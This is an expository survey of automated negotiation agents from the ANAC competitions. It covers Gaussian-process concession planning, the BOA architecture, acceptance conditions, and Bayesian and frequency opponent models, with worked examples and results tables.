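A time-dependent agent needs a suitable value of e before it meets its opponent, unless it can learn from experience how fast to concede. An imitator only reacts to what has already happened. The agent described in *IAMhaggler2011*, by Williams, Robu and colleagues, instead forecasts how its opponent will concede and plans its own concessions accordingly. It came third in ANAC 2011.

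IAMhaggler2011 divides the negotiation into short windows and records the best offer it receives in each, measured by its own utility. Taking the best offer smooths out jumps like the supplier's move from low/slow/short to high/fast/short. The agent then fits a Gaussian process to these points, a statistical method that gives the most likely value of the opponent's offer at each future moment and a standard deviation that measures the uncertainty. The uncertainty is generally larger for moments further ahead.

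From the forecast, the agent picks the time at which it expects the opponent's offers to be worth most, after any discount for delay. It then decides what to ask for at that time. A higher demand is worth more but is less likely to succeed, so the agent maximises

u^r × (the probability that the opponent will then concede at least u)

where r expresses its attitude to risk. Suppose the forecast for that moment is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A risk-neutral agent (r = 1) does best by asking for about 0.48, which has an 88% chance of success. With r = 3, the setting used in ANAC, the best demand is about 0.56, with a 66% chance.

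The agent moves its target towards this demand in a straight line, which it redraws after each window, when it has a new forecast. It then picks a random bid from those within 0.025 of the current target. If the target falls below the best offer the opponent has made, the agent proposes that offer back, since the opponent is likely to accept its own bid.

*Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents* (Williams, Robu and colleagues) reports tests of an agent against the six best agents of ANAC 2010, in that year's three domains, with and without discounting. The risk-neutral version had the highest average score, 0.492, followed by Agent K with 0.430. Most of its advantage came from the largest domain, and some rivals scored higher in the smaller ones.

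A more aggressive version with r = 4 averaged only 0.459, but it lowered its rivals' scores so much that its lead over them grew. When two copies of it negotiated with each other, they averaged 0.605, compared with 0.722 for two copies of the risk-neutral version. Williams and colleagues also examined which mixtures of strategies would be stable, meaning that no single agent would gain by switching. In the largest domain with discounting, when agents could choose between the two versions and Agent K, both stable mixtures contained some risk-neutral and some aggressive agents. An aggressive agent gains from a patient partner's concessions, but two aggressive agents waste time, which lowers both their scores.

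### Planning the whole sequence

The Gaussian process produces a forecast, but moving in a straight line towards the target is still a rule of thumb. Other researchers tried to calculate the best sequence of offers from explicit assumptions about the opponent.

Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, considered a buyer who knows two possible deadlines for the seller and the probability of each. In one case, the buyer gains from delay and can outlast the seller whichever deadline the seller has. The buyer can raise its offer to the seller's likely minimum price by the earlier deadline, or wait for the later one and risk losing the deal. In one set of calculations, waiting was better for the buyer only if the chance of the earlier deadline was below about 30%. The method restricts both agents to time-dependent tactics and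 to bargaining over a single price.

Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues, in *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*, dropped the fixed curve altogether. Their agent starts with an estimate, for every possible deal, of the probability p that the opponent would accept it. A plan is a list of bids to make in order, each one only if the opponent refuses those before it. For a plan of k bids with utilities U₁, U₂ and so on, the expected payoff is

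p₁U₁ + (1 − p₁)[p₂U₂ + (1 − p₂)[p₃U₃ + …]] − c(k)

where c(k) is the cost of allowing for k offers. A deadline is a special case, in which the cost becomes infinite once the plan is too long.

Checking every possible plan would take far too long, but two results shorten the search. The first, the Concession Lemma, is that an optimal plan always orders its bids from highest to lowest utility. If a worse bid came just before a better one, swapping them would raise the expected payoff, because the agent would get the better deal when the opponent would accept either bid and lose nothing when the opponent rejects the better one. The second is that the agent can build the plan greedily, adding whichever bid raises the expected payoff most and stopping when the next bid would cost more than it adds. This finds the best plan as long as each extra offer costs at least as much as the one before.

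In the buyer and supplier example, suppose the supplier accepts each deal with a probability equal to its utility for the supplier. The algorithm first selects low/slow/short, which has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The best addition is low/fast/short, which the buyer offers first because it has the higher utility for the buyer. The two bids together have an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.69, compared with 0.57 in the opposite order. A third bid, middle/fast/short, would add another 0.036. If each offer reduced the payoff by 0.05, the buyer would stop at two bids.

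The same reasoning gives a concession curve for two agents dividing a pie, if the opponent accepts a demand of x with probability 1 − x. *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*, by Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues, had already derived the best demand vⱼ with j offers left:

vⱼ = ½ + ½(vⱼ₋₁)², starting from v₀ = 0

An agent with five offers should ask for about 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.63 and 0.50. Its concessions grow as the deadline approaches, as in a Boulware tactic, but it never concedes as far as its reservation value of zero. Under this assumption, an agent that concedes everything at the deadline gives away too much.

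Baarslag and colleagues compared the greedy algorithm with a linear conceder and the ANAC winners of 2010, 2011 and 2012, using deadlines of 5 to 25 rounds. With 15 rounds, the greedy algorithm's average score was 0.95 in the largest domain, which had 1,600 possible deals, while the others averaged between 0.85 and 0.89. In the smallest domain, which had 27 possible deals, it scored 0.88, no better than the best of the others.

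The test strongly favoured the algorithm. The opponent accepted each deal with a probability equal to its own utility for that deal, and the algorithm knew those probabilities exactly. The experiment also discarded the opponent's counteroffers, from which the other agents could have learned. The formula treats each acceptance as independent, although a supplier that refuses a deal worth 0.8 to it will almost certainly refuse one worth 0.5. The agent can revise its probabilities after each refusal and plan again, but how good the plan is then depends on how well the agent learns what the opponent will accept.

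## When should an agent accept, and which of its parts matters most?

An agent that has prepared its next bid still has to decide whether to send that bid or accept the opponent's latest offer. If it accepts too early, it misses better offers, but if it waits too long, the deadline passes and it gets only its reservation value. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) report in *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* that Agent Smith finished last in the first ANAC, in 2010, because of a programming mistake in its acceptance rule.

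### The BOA architecture

In *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues introduce the BOA architecture, which divides an agent into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance condition. They added it to Genius so that designers could combine parts from different agents. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) calls it "a common framework for developing negotiating agents".

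Suppose the supplier in the earlier example offers low/slow/short with 2% of the time left. A buyer with a BOA design first records the offer and updates its opponent model. Its bidding strategy then sets a target, say 0.7, and finds two bids worth that much, low/slow/long and middle/fast/long. The opponent model estimates that the supplier would prefer the first, so the buyer prepares to send low/slow/long. The buyer checks its acceptance condition only after preparing this bid. If the condition is met, the buyer accepts the supplier's offer. Otherwise, it sends its own bid.

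Many agents decide whether to accept by comparing the supplier's offer with the bid they are about to make, so they need to prepare that bid first. Making acceptance the last step lets the architecture accommodate these agents as well as those with simpler rules, although the buyer may prepare a bid that it never sends.

### Rules for accepting

In the table, u is the incoming offer's utility to the agent that receives it, and t is again the time. The designer chooses c, α, β and T.

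| Acceptance condition | The agent accepts when |
|---|---|
| Constant threshold | u ≥ c |
| Previous bid | α·u + β ≥ the utility of its own last bid |
| Next bid | α·u + β ≥ the utility of the bid it is about to make |
| Time | t ≥ T |
| Combined | u ≥ the utility of its next bid, or t ≥ T and u ≥ the best offer it has received recently |
| Optimal stopping | u ≥ the utility it can expect if it refuses |

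An agent using the next-bid condition with α = 1 and β = 0 accepts any offer at least as good as the one it is about to make. Raising α or β slightly lets it accept slightly worse offers. This was the most common rule among the agents that Baarslag and colleagues examined, and *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025) includes nearly the same rule for negotiating cloud computing contracts.

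Agents can also combine several acceptance conditions. IAMhaggler, which came fourth in 2010, accepts any offer worth at least 0.88. It also accepts an offer whose value, multiplied by 1.02, matches that of its previous or next bid.

The combined condition is for an agent whose bidding strategy still concedes little near the deadline. It estimates what the opponent might still offer from the offers received over a past period as long as the time remaining. At t = 0.98, for example, it considers the offers received since t = 0.96.

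The supplier's offer of low/slow/short is worth 0.6 to the buyer, and the buyer's next bid is worth 0.7. Under the next-bid condition with α = 1 and β = 0, the buyer refuses. Under the combined condition with T = 0.98, it also considers the supplier's other recent offers. If these were all middle/slow/short, worth 0.3 to the buyer, the new offer is better and the buyer accepts. If it refused, it would risk losing the 0.6 to propose a bid worth only 0.3 to the supplier.

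### Testing the rules

To compare acceptance conditions, Baarslag and colleagues removed the acceptance rules from the seven ANAC 2010 agents. They then gave the same new condition to three of the best, Agent K, Yushu and IAMhaggler, and had each negotiate with all seven. The four domains had between 27 and 1,600 possible deals, and the agents played both roles. With 15 repetitions, this made 2,520 negotiations for each of 102 conditions. A selection of the results shows the trade-off between getting a deal and getting a good one:

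| Acceptance condition | Negotiations ending in a deal | Average utility of the deals | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, c = 0.2 | 100% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Threshold, c = 0.55 | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
| Threshold, c = 0.9 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
| Time, T = 0.95 | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Previous bid, α = 1, β = 0 | 80% | 0.851 | 0.680 |
| Next bid, α = 1, β = 0 | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
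| Next bid, α = 1.02, β = 0.04 | 89% | 0.830 | 0.737 |
| Combined, T = 0.98 | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |

A failed negotiation scored zero, so the average score was the share of negotiations that ended in a deal multiplied by the average utility of those deals. An acceptance threshold of 0.9 produced excellent deals but too few of them. The best single threshold across all domains was 0.55, but the right value depended heavily on the domain, so an agent cannot know in advance how much it can reasonably demand. The best threshold was about 0.6 in the sale of bicycle parts, where the two sides' interests conflicted strongly, and between 0.7 and 0.8 in a grocery-shopping domain.

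The next-bid condition adjusts to the domain through the agent's own bids, but it relies on the bidding strategy to concede in time. The combined condition led to agreement in many negotiations that would otherwise have failed, and it scored about 12% higher on average than the plain next-bid condition. It also scored higher than the agents' original acceptance rules, which averaged 0.737.

A stricter version required an offer at least as good as any since the start of the negotiation. It reached deals in only 93% of negotiations and also averaged 0.737. One unusually good early offer can set a standard that the opponent never meets again.

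The experiment probably exaggerated how much an agent loses by being strict. None of the opponents could accept an offer, so a negotiation could succeed only if the agent being tested accepted. In an ordinary negotiation, an agent that refuses every offer may still get a deal if the other side accepts one of its own. Baarslag and colleagues also removed discount factors, so waiting until the last moment did not reduce the value of a deal.

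### Calculating when to stop

The combined condition makes only a rough guess about future offers. If an agent knows how likely each future offer is, it can calculate exactly what it should expect from refusing. Baarslag and Hindriks (2013), in *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, treat this as an optimal stopping problem, in which offers arrive one at a time and a refused offer may never return. With j offers still to come, the agent should accept if the current offer is worth at least vⱼ:

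vⱼ = the average of max(X, vⱼ₋₁), starting from v₀ = 0

Here X is the uncertain utility of the next offer. The maximum appears because the agent will face the same choice again and accept the next offer only if it is worth at least as much as continuing.

Suppose the buyer expects the supplier to choose each remaining offer at random from the twelve deals. If no more offers are coming, the buyer should accept anything. If one more is coming, refusing is worth 0.5, the average of the buyer's utilities for the twelve deals. If two are coming, the buyer can take the next offer if it is worth more than 0.5 and otherwise wait for the last one, which makes refusing worth 0.625. The buyer should therefore accept low/slow/short, worth 0.6, if it expects one more offer, but refuse it if it expects two.

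If every utility from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the values of vⱼ equal the best demands given earlier for an agent dividing a pie.

Against an opponent that proposed random divisions of a pie, optimal stopping earned an average of 0.86 with 10 rounds and 0.98 with 100. It beat every 2010 and 2011 ANAC agent that Baarslag and Hindriks tested. Its advantage over simpler rules is greatest when few offers remain. With two random offers to come, optimal stopping earns 0.625 and the best fixed threshold earns 0.593. With a hundred to come, optimal stopping earns 0.981 and the best fixed threshold 0.969.

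When opponents do not know an agent's preferences, their offers can look random to it, even though real opponents do not bid at random. In ANAC 2011, only a quarter of the moves improved on the previous offer from the receiver's point of view. But most opponents change the range of their offers over time, so the agent has to forecast that range.

Baarslag and Hindriks used the Gaussian process method from IAMhaggler2011 for these forecasts. The first version made the agent hold out for too much, because the method learns only from the best offer in each time window and so overestimates the typical offer. A cruder version treated every value between zero and a high estimate of the opponent's best offer as equally likely. Against time-dependent opponents, it outscored every other agent without perfect forecasts.

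The model's main limitation, as Baarslag acknowledges, is that it leaves out how a refusal affects the opponent. This did not matter against time-dependent opponents, but a supplier that imitates the buyer may stop conceding if the buyer keeps refusing and repeating its opening demand.

### Swapping parts between agents

A better acceptance condition is useful to other designers only if they can add it to their own agents. Baarslag and colleagues rebuilt 21 agents from the 2010 to 2012 ANAC competitions as BOA agents, and could separate most of them completely into components. They checked each copy by fixing the agents' random choices and running it alongside its original. All the copies made exactly the same moves as their originals except those of AgentMR and AgentLG, which originally checked the incoming offer before preparing a bid.

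Some agents' parts could not be separated. The bidding strategy and acceptance condition of CUHKAgent, the 2012 winner, shared so many variables that only the bidding strategy could be reused. Other agents could not use the opponent models of Gahboninho and BRAMAgent, because those models could not estimate the utility of an arbitrary bid. Baarslag and colleagues left two more agents whole, one of which chose its offers from those of 17 other agents.

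They then kept each agent's bidding strategy and searched for a better opponent model and acceptance condition to go with it. They tested the combinations of three models and 15 acceptance conditions against the eight ANAC 2012 agents. They saved a great deal of time by testing all the acceptance conditions at once in each negotiation, recording when each would have accepted. This works because two agents that differ only in their acceptance conditions make identical bids until one of them accepts.

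Of the 19 agents considered, 16 did better with new parts. The table gives some of the results over six domains:

| Source of the bidding strategy | Gain in average utility | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAMcrazyHaggler | 0.190 | 12 | 4 |
| Nozomi | 0.160 | 11 | 4 |
| HardHeaded | 0.134 | 9 | 3 |
| IAMhaggler2012 | 0.059 | 8 | 4 |
| Agent K | 0.047 | 6 | 4 |
| Gahboninho | 0.006 | 2 | 2 |
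| CUHKAgent | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

A better acceptance condition often improved an agent more than a better opponent model did. The three opponent models differed little in their effect, and optimal stopping was the best acceptance condition for 12 of the 16 improved agents. IAMcrazyHaggler and HardHeaded, the 2011 ANAC winner, both improved most when given optimal stopping and IAMhaggler's opponent model.

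The gains for the two strongest agents were tiny, although Baarslag and colleagues describe all 16 improvements as considerable. They also chose the best of up to 45 combinations using the same tournament results they report, so some of the smaller gains may be due to luck.

The experimental setup also limits the results. The 2010 agents could not handle discount factors or reservation values, so Baarslag and colleagues removed both, which favoured acceptance conditions that delay agreement. They also replaced the time limit with a limit of 3,000 rounds, and ran four of the improved agents only in the four smallest domains, which had at most 1,600 possible deals.

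### Which part matters most?

The recombination study kept the bidding strategies fixed, so it could not show how much they matter compared with the other parts. For his thesis, Baarslag varied all three parts, combining 11 bidding strategies, 6 options for the opponent model (including none) and 24 acceptance conditions into 1,584 agents. Each agent played each of seven opponents five times in each of five domains, for 277,200 negotiations in total.

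He then calculated how much of the variation in the agents' average scores came from each part. The bidding strategy accounted for 58%, the acceptance condition for 12% and the opponent model for 4%. The remaining 26% came from how well particular parts worked together. For example, a good acceptance condition can make up for a poor bidding strategy by accepting the opponent's offers.

These shares depend on the opponent. Against an extremely stubborn time-dependent opponent (e = 0.02), the bidding strategy accounted for 77% of the variation and the acceptance condition for 5%, because the opponent's offers hardly improved and any deal depended on how the agent conceded. Against a very generous opponent (e = 5), the bidding strategy's share fell to 42% and the acceptance condition's rose to 45%, because the agent could gain a lot by waiting for the right moment.

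Parts that did well on average also did well together. Agents built from the best group of each part averaged 0.79, compared with 0.61 for those built from the worst groups. Baarslag and his colleagues used the same approach to build The Fawkes, which won ANAC 2013.

The 4% for opponent models mostly reflects how similarly the options performed, since five of the six were advanced models taken from ANAC agents. It does not show that knowing the opponent's preferences is nearly worthless. Agents with any of these five models averaged about 0.72, compared with 0.69 for agents that had no model and chose at random among bids they valued about equally. With 3,000 rounds, an agent without a model could also try many of those bids until the opponent accepted one, which would be much harder in a negotiation of only ten or twenty offers.

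## How does an agent work out what its opponent wants?

Two programs that exchange only structured offers have almost no other evidence about each other, so opponent models rely on hints in those offers. For example, if the supplier lowers its price from high to middle before improving its slow delivery or short warranty, that suggests price matters least to it.

### What an agent can estimate

Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, reviewed methods from 1997 to 2014 and found that these methods estimate four things: the opponent's preferences, the offers it will accept, its deadline and its bidding strategy.

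With additive utilities, preferences consist of the issue weights and a score for each value. Even if the buyer knows only how the supplier ranks the issues, it can look for trades in which it gives way on those that matter more to the supplier. The buyer can also learn from refusals. If the supplier has offered low/slow/short and then rejects low/slow/long, it probably cares about the warranty.

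When price is the only issue, the offers an opponent will accept depend on its reservation value, the worst price it will agree to. In the most popular method for estimating this value, by Zeng and Sycara, the agent lists possible reservation values, gives each a probability and revises the probabilities after every offer. The estimate often depends on the opponent's deadline. A seller that opens at £25 and comes down by £1 a round has a reservation value of £17 if it reaches its limit in round 8, but £15 if it does so in round 10. The buyer needs to know either the deadline or the reservation value to work out the other. Most estimation methods also assume that the opponent's concessions follow a known type of curve, and extending them to several issues was still an open problem in 2015.

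An agent can predict the opponent's next bid by fitting a curve to its past offers. If the agent does not know what type of curve to expect, it can use a more flexible model, such as IAMhaggler2011's Gaussian process or a neural network trained on earlier negotiations.

ANAC agents have mostly modelled preferences, using either Bayesian models or simple counts.

### The Bayesian model

An agent using a Bayesian model starts with a list of hypotheses about the opponent, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities after every bid. Many negotiations last only 5 to 30 moves and a single bid reveals little, so Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, needed a list that an agent could narrow down quickly.

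Each of their hypotheses combines a ranking of the issues with a pattern of scores for each issue. The model converts a ranking into weights with the formula

wᵢ = 2rᵢ / (n(n + 1))

where n is the number of issues and rᵢ is 1 for the least important issue and n for the most important. Three issues therefore get weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The scores for an issue can rise steadily from one end of its range to the other, fall steadily, or rise to a peak and fall again. For the supplier, this makes six rankings, three patterns for price and two each for delivery and warranty, or 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 hypotheses.

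The buyer can calculate what a bid would be worth to the supplier under each hypothesis, but it needs something to compare the result with. Hindriks and Tykhonov assume that the opponent opens with its best bid and then concedes 0.05 per round, so its bid in round t should be worth about u′(t) = 1 − 0.05t, counting the opening bid as round 0. The closer a hypothesis comes to this figure, the more likely it makes the bid:

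P(bid | h) = (1 / (σ√(2π))) · exp(−(u(bid | h) − u′(t))² / (2σ²))

Here u(bid | h) is the bid's utility under hypothesis h, and σ sets how far the opponent may stray from the assumed pace. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability of each hypothesis:

new P(h) = P(h) · P(bid | h) / (the sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

Suppose the buyer already knows that the supplier prefers a high price, slow delivery and a short warranty, so only the six rankings are in doubt. The supplier bids high/slow/short, middle/slow/short and low/slow/short, which the model expects to be worth 1, 0.95 and 0.90 to it. With σ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the results are:

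| Importance of price to the supplier | Utility of the three bids | Probability after three bids |
|---|---|---|
| Least important | 1.00, 0.92, 0.83 | 96% |
| In the middle | 1.00, 0.83, 0.67 | 4% |
| Most important | 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 | under 0.01% |

Averaged over the hypotheses, the estimated weights are 0.17 for price, 0.41 for delivery and 0.41 for warranty, compared with true weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The estimates for delivery and warranty are the same because the supplier has not changed its offer on either, which leaves the model no evidence to distinguish them.

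The estimate for price depends entirely on the assumed pace of concession. A supplier that cared most about price but conceded quickly could make the same three bids, and the model would still assign a 96% probability to price mattering least. A smaller σ makes the model learn faster but also makes it more confident when the assumed pace is wrong.

The list of hypotheses also grows very quickly. With ten issues and three patterns for each, it has over 200 billion entries. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore designed a scalable version that learns the weight and scores of each issue separately. It updates one at a time, holding the others at their current average estimates.

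Hindriks and Tykhonov tested their agents against a single opponent. In a domain with 810,000 possible deals, the Bayesian agent got 0.83 and its opponent got 0.76. An agent that considered only its own utilities got 0.64, and its opponent got 0.56. A third agent, which chose bids similar to the opponent's last offer, did nearly as well as the Bayesian one, with 0.78 for itself and 0.77 for its opponent. In the ten-issue domain about a police union and a city, the scalable version performed about as well as the similarity-based agent, but it made some large "unfortunate" moves when it had no prior knowledge of the domain. Hindriks and Tykhonov left the accuracy of the learned preferences for later work.

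### Counting what changes

Frequency models treat an issue as important to the opponent if its value rarely changes between bids, and a value as attractive if the opponent offers it often. They need no assumption about how quickly the opponent concedes. The best-known version comes from the HardHeaded agent.

A simple frequency model starts with equal weights and adds 0.1 to an issue each time its value stays the same. At the end it scales the weights to add up to 1. The supplier's three bids give:

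| | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After middle/slow/short | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| After low/slow/short | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Scaled to add up to 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| True weights | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The model correctly ranks price as the least important issue. Like the Bayesian model, it gives delivery and warranty equal weights, which will stay equal until the supplier changes its offer on one of them.

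To score values, the model counts how often each value has appeared and divides by the highest count for that issue. It correctly scores slow delivery and a short warranty 1 and their alternatives 0. But the supplier has offered each price once, and the model counts a late concession the same as an opening demand, so all three prices score 1, as if the supplier did not care about price.

These errors do little harm if the buyer uses the model only to choose between bids that it values equally. The buyer's table contains four pairs of equally valuable deals, and in each pair the model gives the higher estimate to the deal the supplier prefers. For example, low/slow/short and middle/fast/short are both worth 0.6 to the buyer. The model estimates their value to the supplier at 1.00 and 0.62, and the true values are 0.8 and 0.6.

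The N.A.S.H. agent treats the values in the opponent's first bid as the opponent's favourites and gives an issue more weight the more often its favourite value reappears. Value models weight all issues equally and estimate only the value scores. CUHKAgent's value model uses only the first 100 different bids.

### How accurate are the models?

Researchers can check a model after the negotiation by comparing its estimates with the opponent's real utility function. One common measure is the correlation between the estimated and real utilities of all possible deals, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For the simple frequency model, the correlation over the twelve deals is 0.91 after the supplier's first bid, 0.94 after the second and 0.93 after the third. The third bid makes the model slightly worse because it raises the score of a low price, which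 the supplier likes least. If the buyer had assumed that the supplier's preferences were the opposite of its own, the correlation would have been 0.62.

Baarslag found a similar decline in a much larger test. He recorded the bids of opponents that neither adapted nor accepted anything, in 45 scenarios with between 180 and 188,160 possible deals. He fed the same 1,395 recordings, up to 5,000 rounds long, to every model. Many models became less accurate as the negotiation went on, even against opponents that conceded steadily. The frequency and value models declined mostly because of the problem in the example, and the Bayesian models declined mostly because their assumptions about pace matched the opponents less over time.

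CUHKAgent's value model was the most accurate on average, because it stopped learning before most of the misleading late bids arrived. Baarslag also tested Bayesian models that were given the exact amount the opponent was conceding. They improved steadily but remained far less accurate than CUHKAgent's model.

Ignoring late bids is risky against an opponent that starts with modest demands and raises them. CUHKAgent's model did poorly against such opponents, which revealed their favourite values only after the model had stopped learning. An opponent could exploit this weakness.

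### What is a model worth?

Agents without opponent models took the first three places in ANAC 2010, so it was unclear whether modelling was worth the trouble. *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* (2012) tackled this question with a tournament that Baarslag's thesis also reports. Four time-dependent agents, with e between 0.1 and 2, each played with no model, with one of six models taken from other agents, and with perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences. Whenever an agent had several bids of similar value to itself, it sent the one that its model rated best for the opponent. The agents faced eight opponents in seven domains, with these average scores:

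| Opponent model | Three-minute deadline | Deadline in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded (frequency) | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| Agent X (frequency) | 0.7257 | 0.7191 |
| N.A.S.H. (frequency) | 0.7257 | 0.7192 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| Agent Smith (frequency) | 0.7156 | 0.7199 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Scalable Bayesian | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |

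With the three-minute deadline, even perfect knowledge of the opponent's preferences added only 0.016 on average, and HardHeaded's model achieved 84% of that gain. The gain varied widely between domains. Modelling made no significant difference in three small domains, but perfect knowledge added 0.041 in the largest, which had 188,160 possible deals. A large domain has relatively few Pareto-optimal deals, so an agent that picks at random among bids of equal value to itself is more likely to miss one that is better for the opponent.

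Agent Smith's model came first among the six when the deadline was a number of rounds but fifth when it was three minutes, because the model is slow. With the three-minute deadline, negotiations using it averaged 4,745 rounds, compared with 7,352 for agents without a model, so the agents had fewer chances to find a good deal. With a deadline in rounds, they could compute for as long as they needed. The scalable Bayesian model also did better than no model with a deadline in rounds and worse with the three-minute deadline.

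The benefit of perfect knowledge also depended on the opponent. It added 0.068 against Gahboninho and 0.040 against IAMcrazyHaggler, but less than 0.01 against each of the other six. IAMcrazyHaggler bids at random, which violates the Bayesian models' assumption of steady concession. Both Bayesian models did slightly worse against it than no model, while the frequency models gained between 0.029 and 0.039. A frequency model rates IAMcrazyHaggler's past bids as about equally good for that agent, which is roughly correct.

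One of the other opponents never conceded and kept repeating its best bid, which revealed its favourite values but not its weights. If the supplier only repeated high/slow/short, the simple frequency model would leave all three weights at one third. In the tournament, agents gained 0.0085 from HardHeaded's model against the stubborn opponent, exactly as much as from perfect knowledge, because knowing more about an opponent that would not move was of little use.

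Baarslag ran another 44,800 negotiations, each limited to 1,000 rounds, to measure more directly how accuracy affects payoff. He combined eight bidding strategies with 14 options for the opponent model and used larger, more competitive domains. Payoff rose almost linearly with the model's accuracy. The frequency and value models did nearly as well as perfect knowledge, but the Bayesian models did worse than no model. Models that grew less accurate over time could still do well, because most negotiations ended before late bids had reduced their accuracy much.

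According to Baarslag, a model that is 70% accurate already achieves 90% of the best possible performance. His scale runs from the worst possible model, which gets every preference backwards, to perfect knowledge. An agent without a model already scores well above zero on that scale, so the 70% accurate model achieves less than 90% of the possible gain from modelling.

How accurately a model estimated the issue weights poorly predicted how much an agent would earn. The best predictor was how well the model identified the Pareto-optimal deals. The simple frequency model, for example, gets the weights wrong, but an agent using it still makes the right choice between bids it values equally.

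These results favour simple models, at least for agents that use them to choose among similar bids. Hendrikx reached the same conclusion in *Evaluating the Quality of Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiations* about The Negotiator Reloaded, an agent he had built with Alex Dirkzwager, which came third in ANAC 2012. The two decided afterwards that a frequency model would have been a better choice.

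### ChargingBoul and models that use language

*ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a more recent agent that combines a frequency model with a simple way of classifying the opponent's strategy. The agent competed in ANAC 2022, where agents could store data about opponents they would meet again. It came second with an average utility of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner.

After each negotiation, ChargingBoul calculates two numbers from the opponent's bids. The unique bid index measures how late the opponent began to make new bids. ChargingBoul splits the list of bids in half and counts the distinct bids in each half. If the later half has more, it adds 1 to the index and repeats the process on that half. An opponent that made the same bid 62 times and then two new ones would get an index of 5. The average utility index works the same way, but it compares how much the bids in each half are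 worth to ChargingBoul on average.

ChargingBoul classifies an opponent as Boulware if its unique bid index is 5 or more. It classifies any other opponent as a hardliner if its average utility index is 2 or less, and as a conceder if it is higher. The next time ChargingBoul meets a Boulware opponent, it sets its concession curve to e = 0.2 × 2^(5 − unique bid index). An index of 5 gives e = 0.2 and an index of 7 gives e = 0.05, so it holds out longer against opponents that concede later. Against a conceder, it lowers its minimum demand from 0.5 to 0.4 to make a deal more likely.

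ChargingBoul uses its frequency model near the deadline. Against a stubborn (Boulware) opponent, it lowers its minimum to 0.3. It may also propose the best offer it has received, but only if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by the model's estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. This limits how much the opponent can gain from waiting.

The evidence does not show how much these models contributed, and Shymanski did not test ChargingBoul without its frequency model. After the tournament, the organisers reran it with a corrected version of another agent, and ChargingBoul came first with 0.742. It also came first when the agents played without their learning mechanisms, so learning about opponents from earlier encounters cannot fully explain its success. In a later test by the designers of the ANOTO agent, ChargingBoul came only tenth, with 0.62.

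Two papers from 2026 use language models for opponent modelling. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, a language model plays the opponent. It receives the rules and the history of the negotiation, summarises how the opponent has behaved, and replies as the opponent might. An agent can use these replies to test a move before making it.

*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) builds on Hindriks and Tykhonov's method. It keeps the list of hypotheses, the additive utilities and the assumed rate of concession, and adds a language model that extracts evidence from what the opponent says. Suppose the supplier in the running example remarked that repairs were ruining it. If the remark was honest, the buyer could give the warranty more weight than delivery in its model of the supplier's preferences before the supplier had changed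 its offer on either.

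## What kind of agent wins, and how efficient are the deals?

HardHeaded, the winner of ANAC 2011, was a fairly simple agent that adapted little to its opponents. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) examined why it won and whether it would have won against a different mix of opponents.

Eighteen teams each entered an agent and a domain. The eight agents with the highest average scores went on to a final, which used eight domains the finalists had submitted. Baarslag and colleagues later repeated the final 30 times to get reliable averages.

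### HardHeaded, Gahboninho and the other finalists

HardHeaded, from Delft University of Technology, lowers its target along a curve that its designers tuned in advance on sample domains. If deals lose value with delay, it starts as a Boulware agent and switches to a conceder tactic partway through. Among bids worth about the same to it, it sends the one that its frequency model rates best for the opponent.

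Gahboninho, from Bar-Ilan University, came second. Over its first few bids, it concedes steadily to a utility of 0.9 while measuring how much the opponent's offers vary. It then concedes almost nothing more if the opponent seems to be conceding or adapting, but gives way to an even tougher opponent to avoid ending without a deal. It sends random bids above its target without modeling preferences, which is fast enough that it can try a great many bids.

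The table gives the finalists' average scores overall and in five of the eight domains:

| Agent | Overall | Nice or Die | Energy | Laptop | Grocery | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.571 | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.724 | 0.958 |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.546 | 0.682 | 0.730 | 0.668 | 0.946 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.300 | 0.543 | 0.750 | 0.726 | 0.864 |
| Agent K2 | 0.681 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.655 | 0.717 | 0.921 |
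| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.320 | 0.519 | 0.651 | 0.733 | 0.930 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.571 | 0.432 | 0.631 | 0.725 | 0.803 |
| Nice Tit for Tat | 0.678 | 0.425 | 0.509 | 0.668 | 0.753 | 0.786 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.137 | 0.037 | 0.641 | 0.765 | 0.951 |

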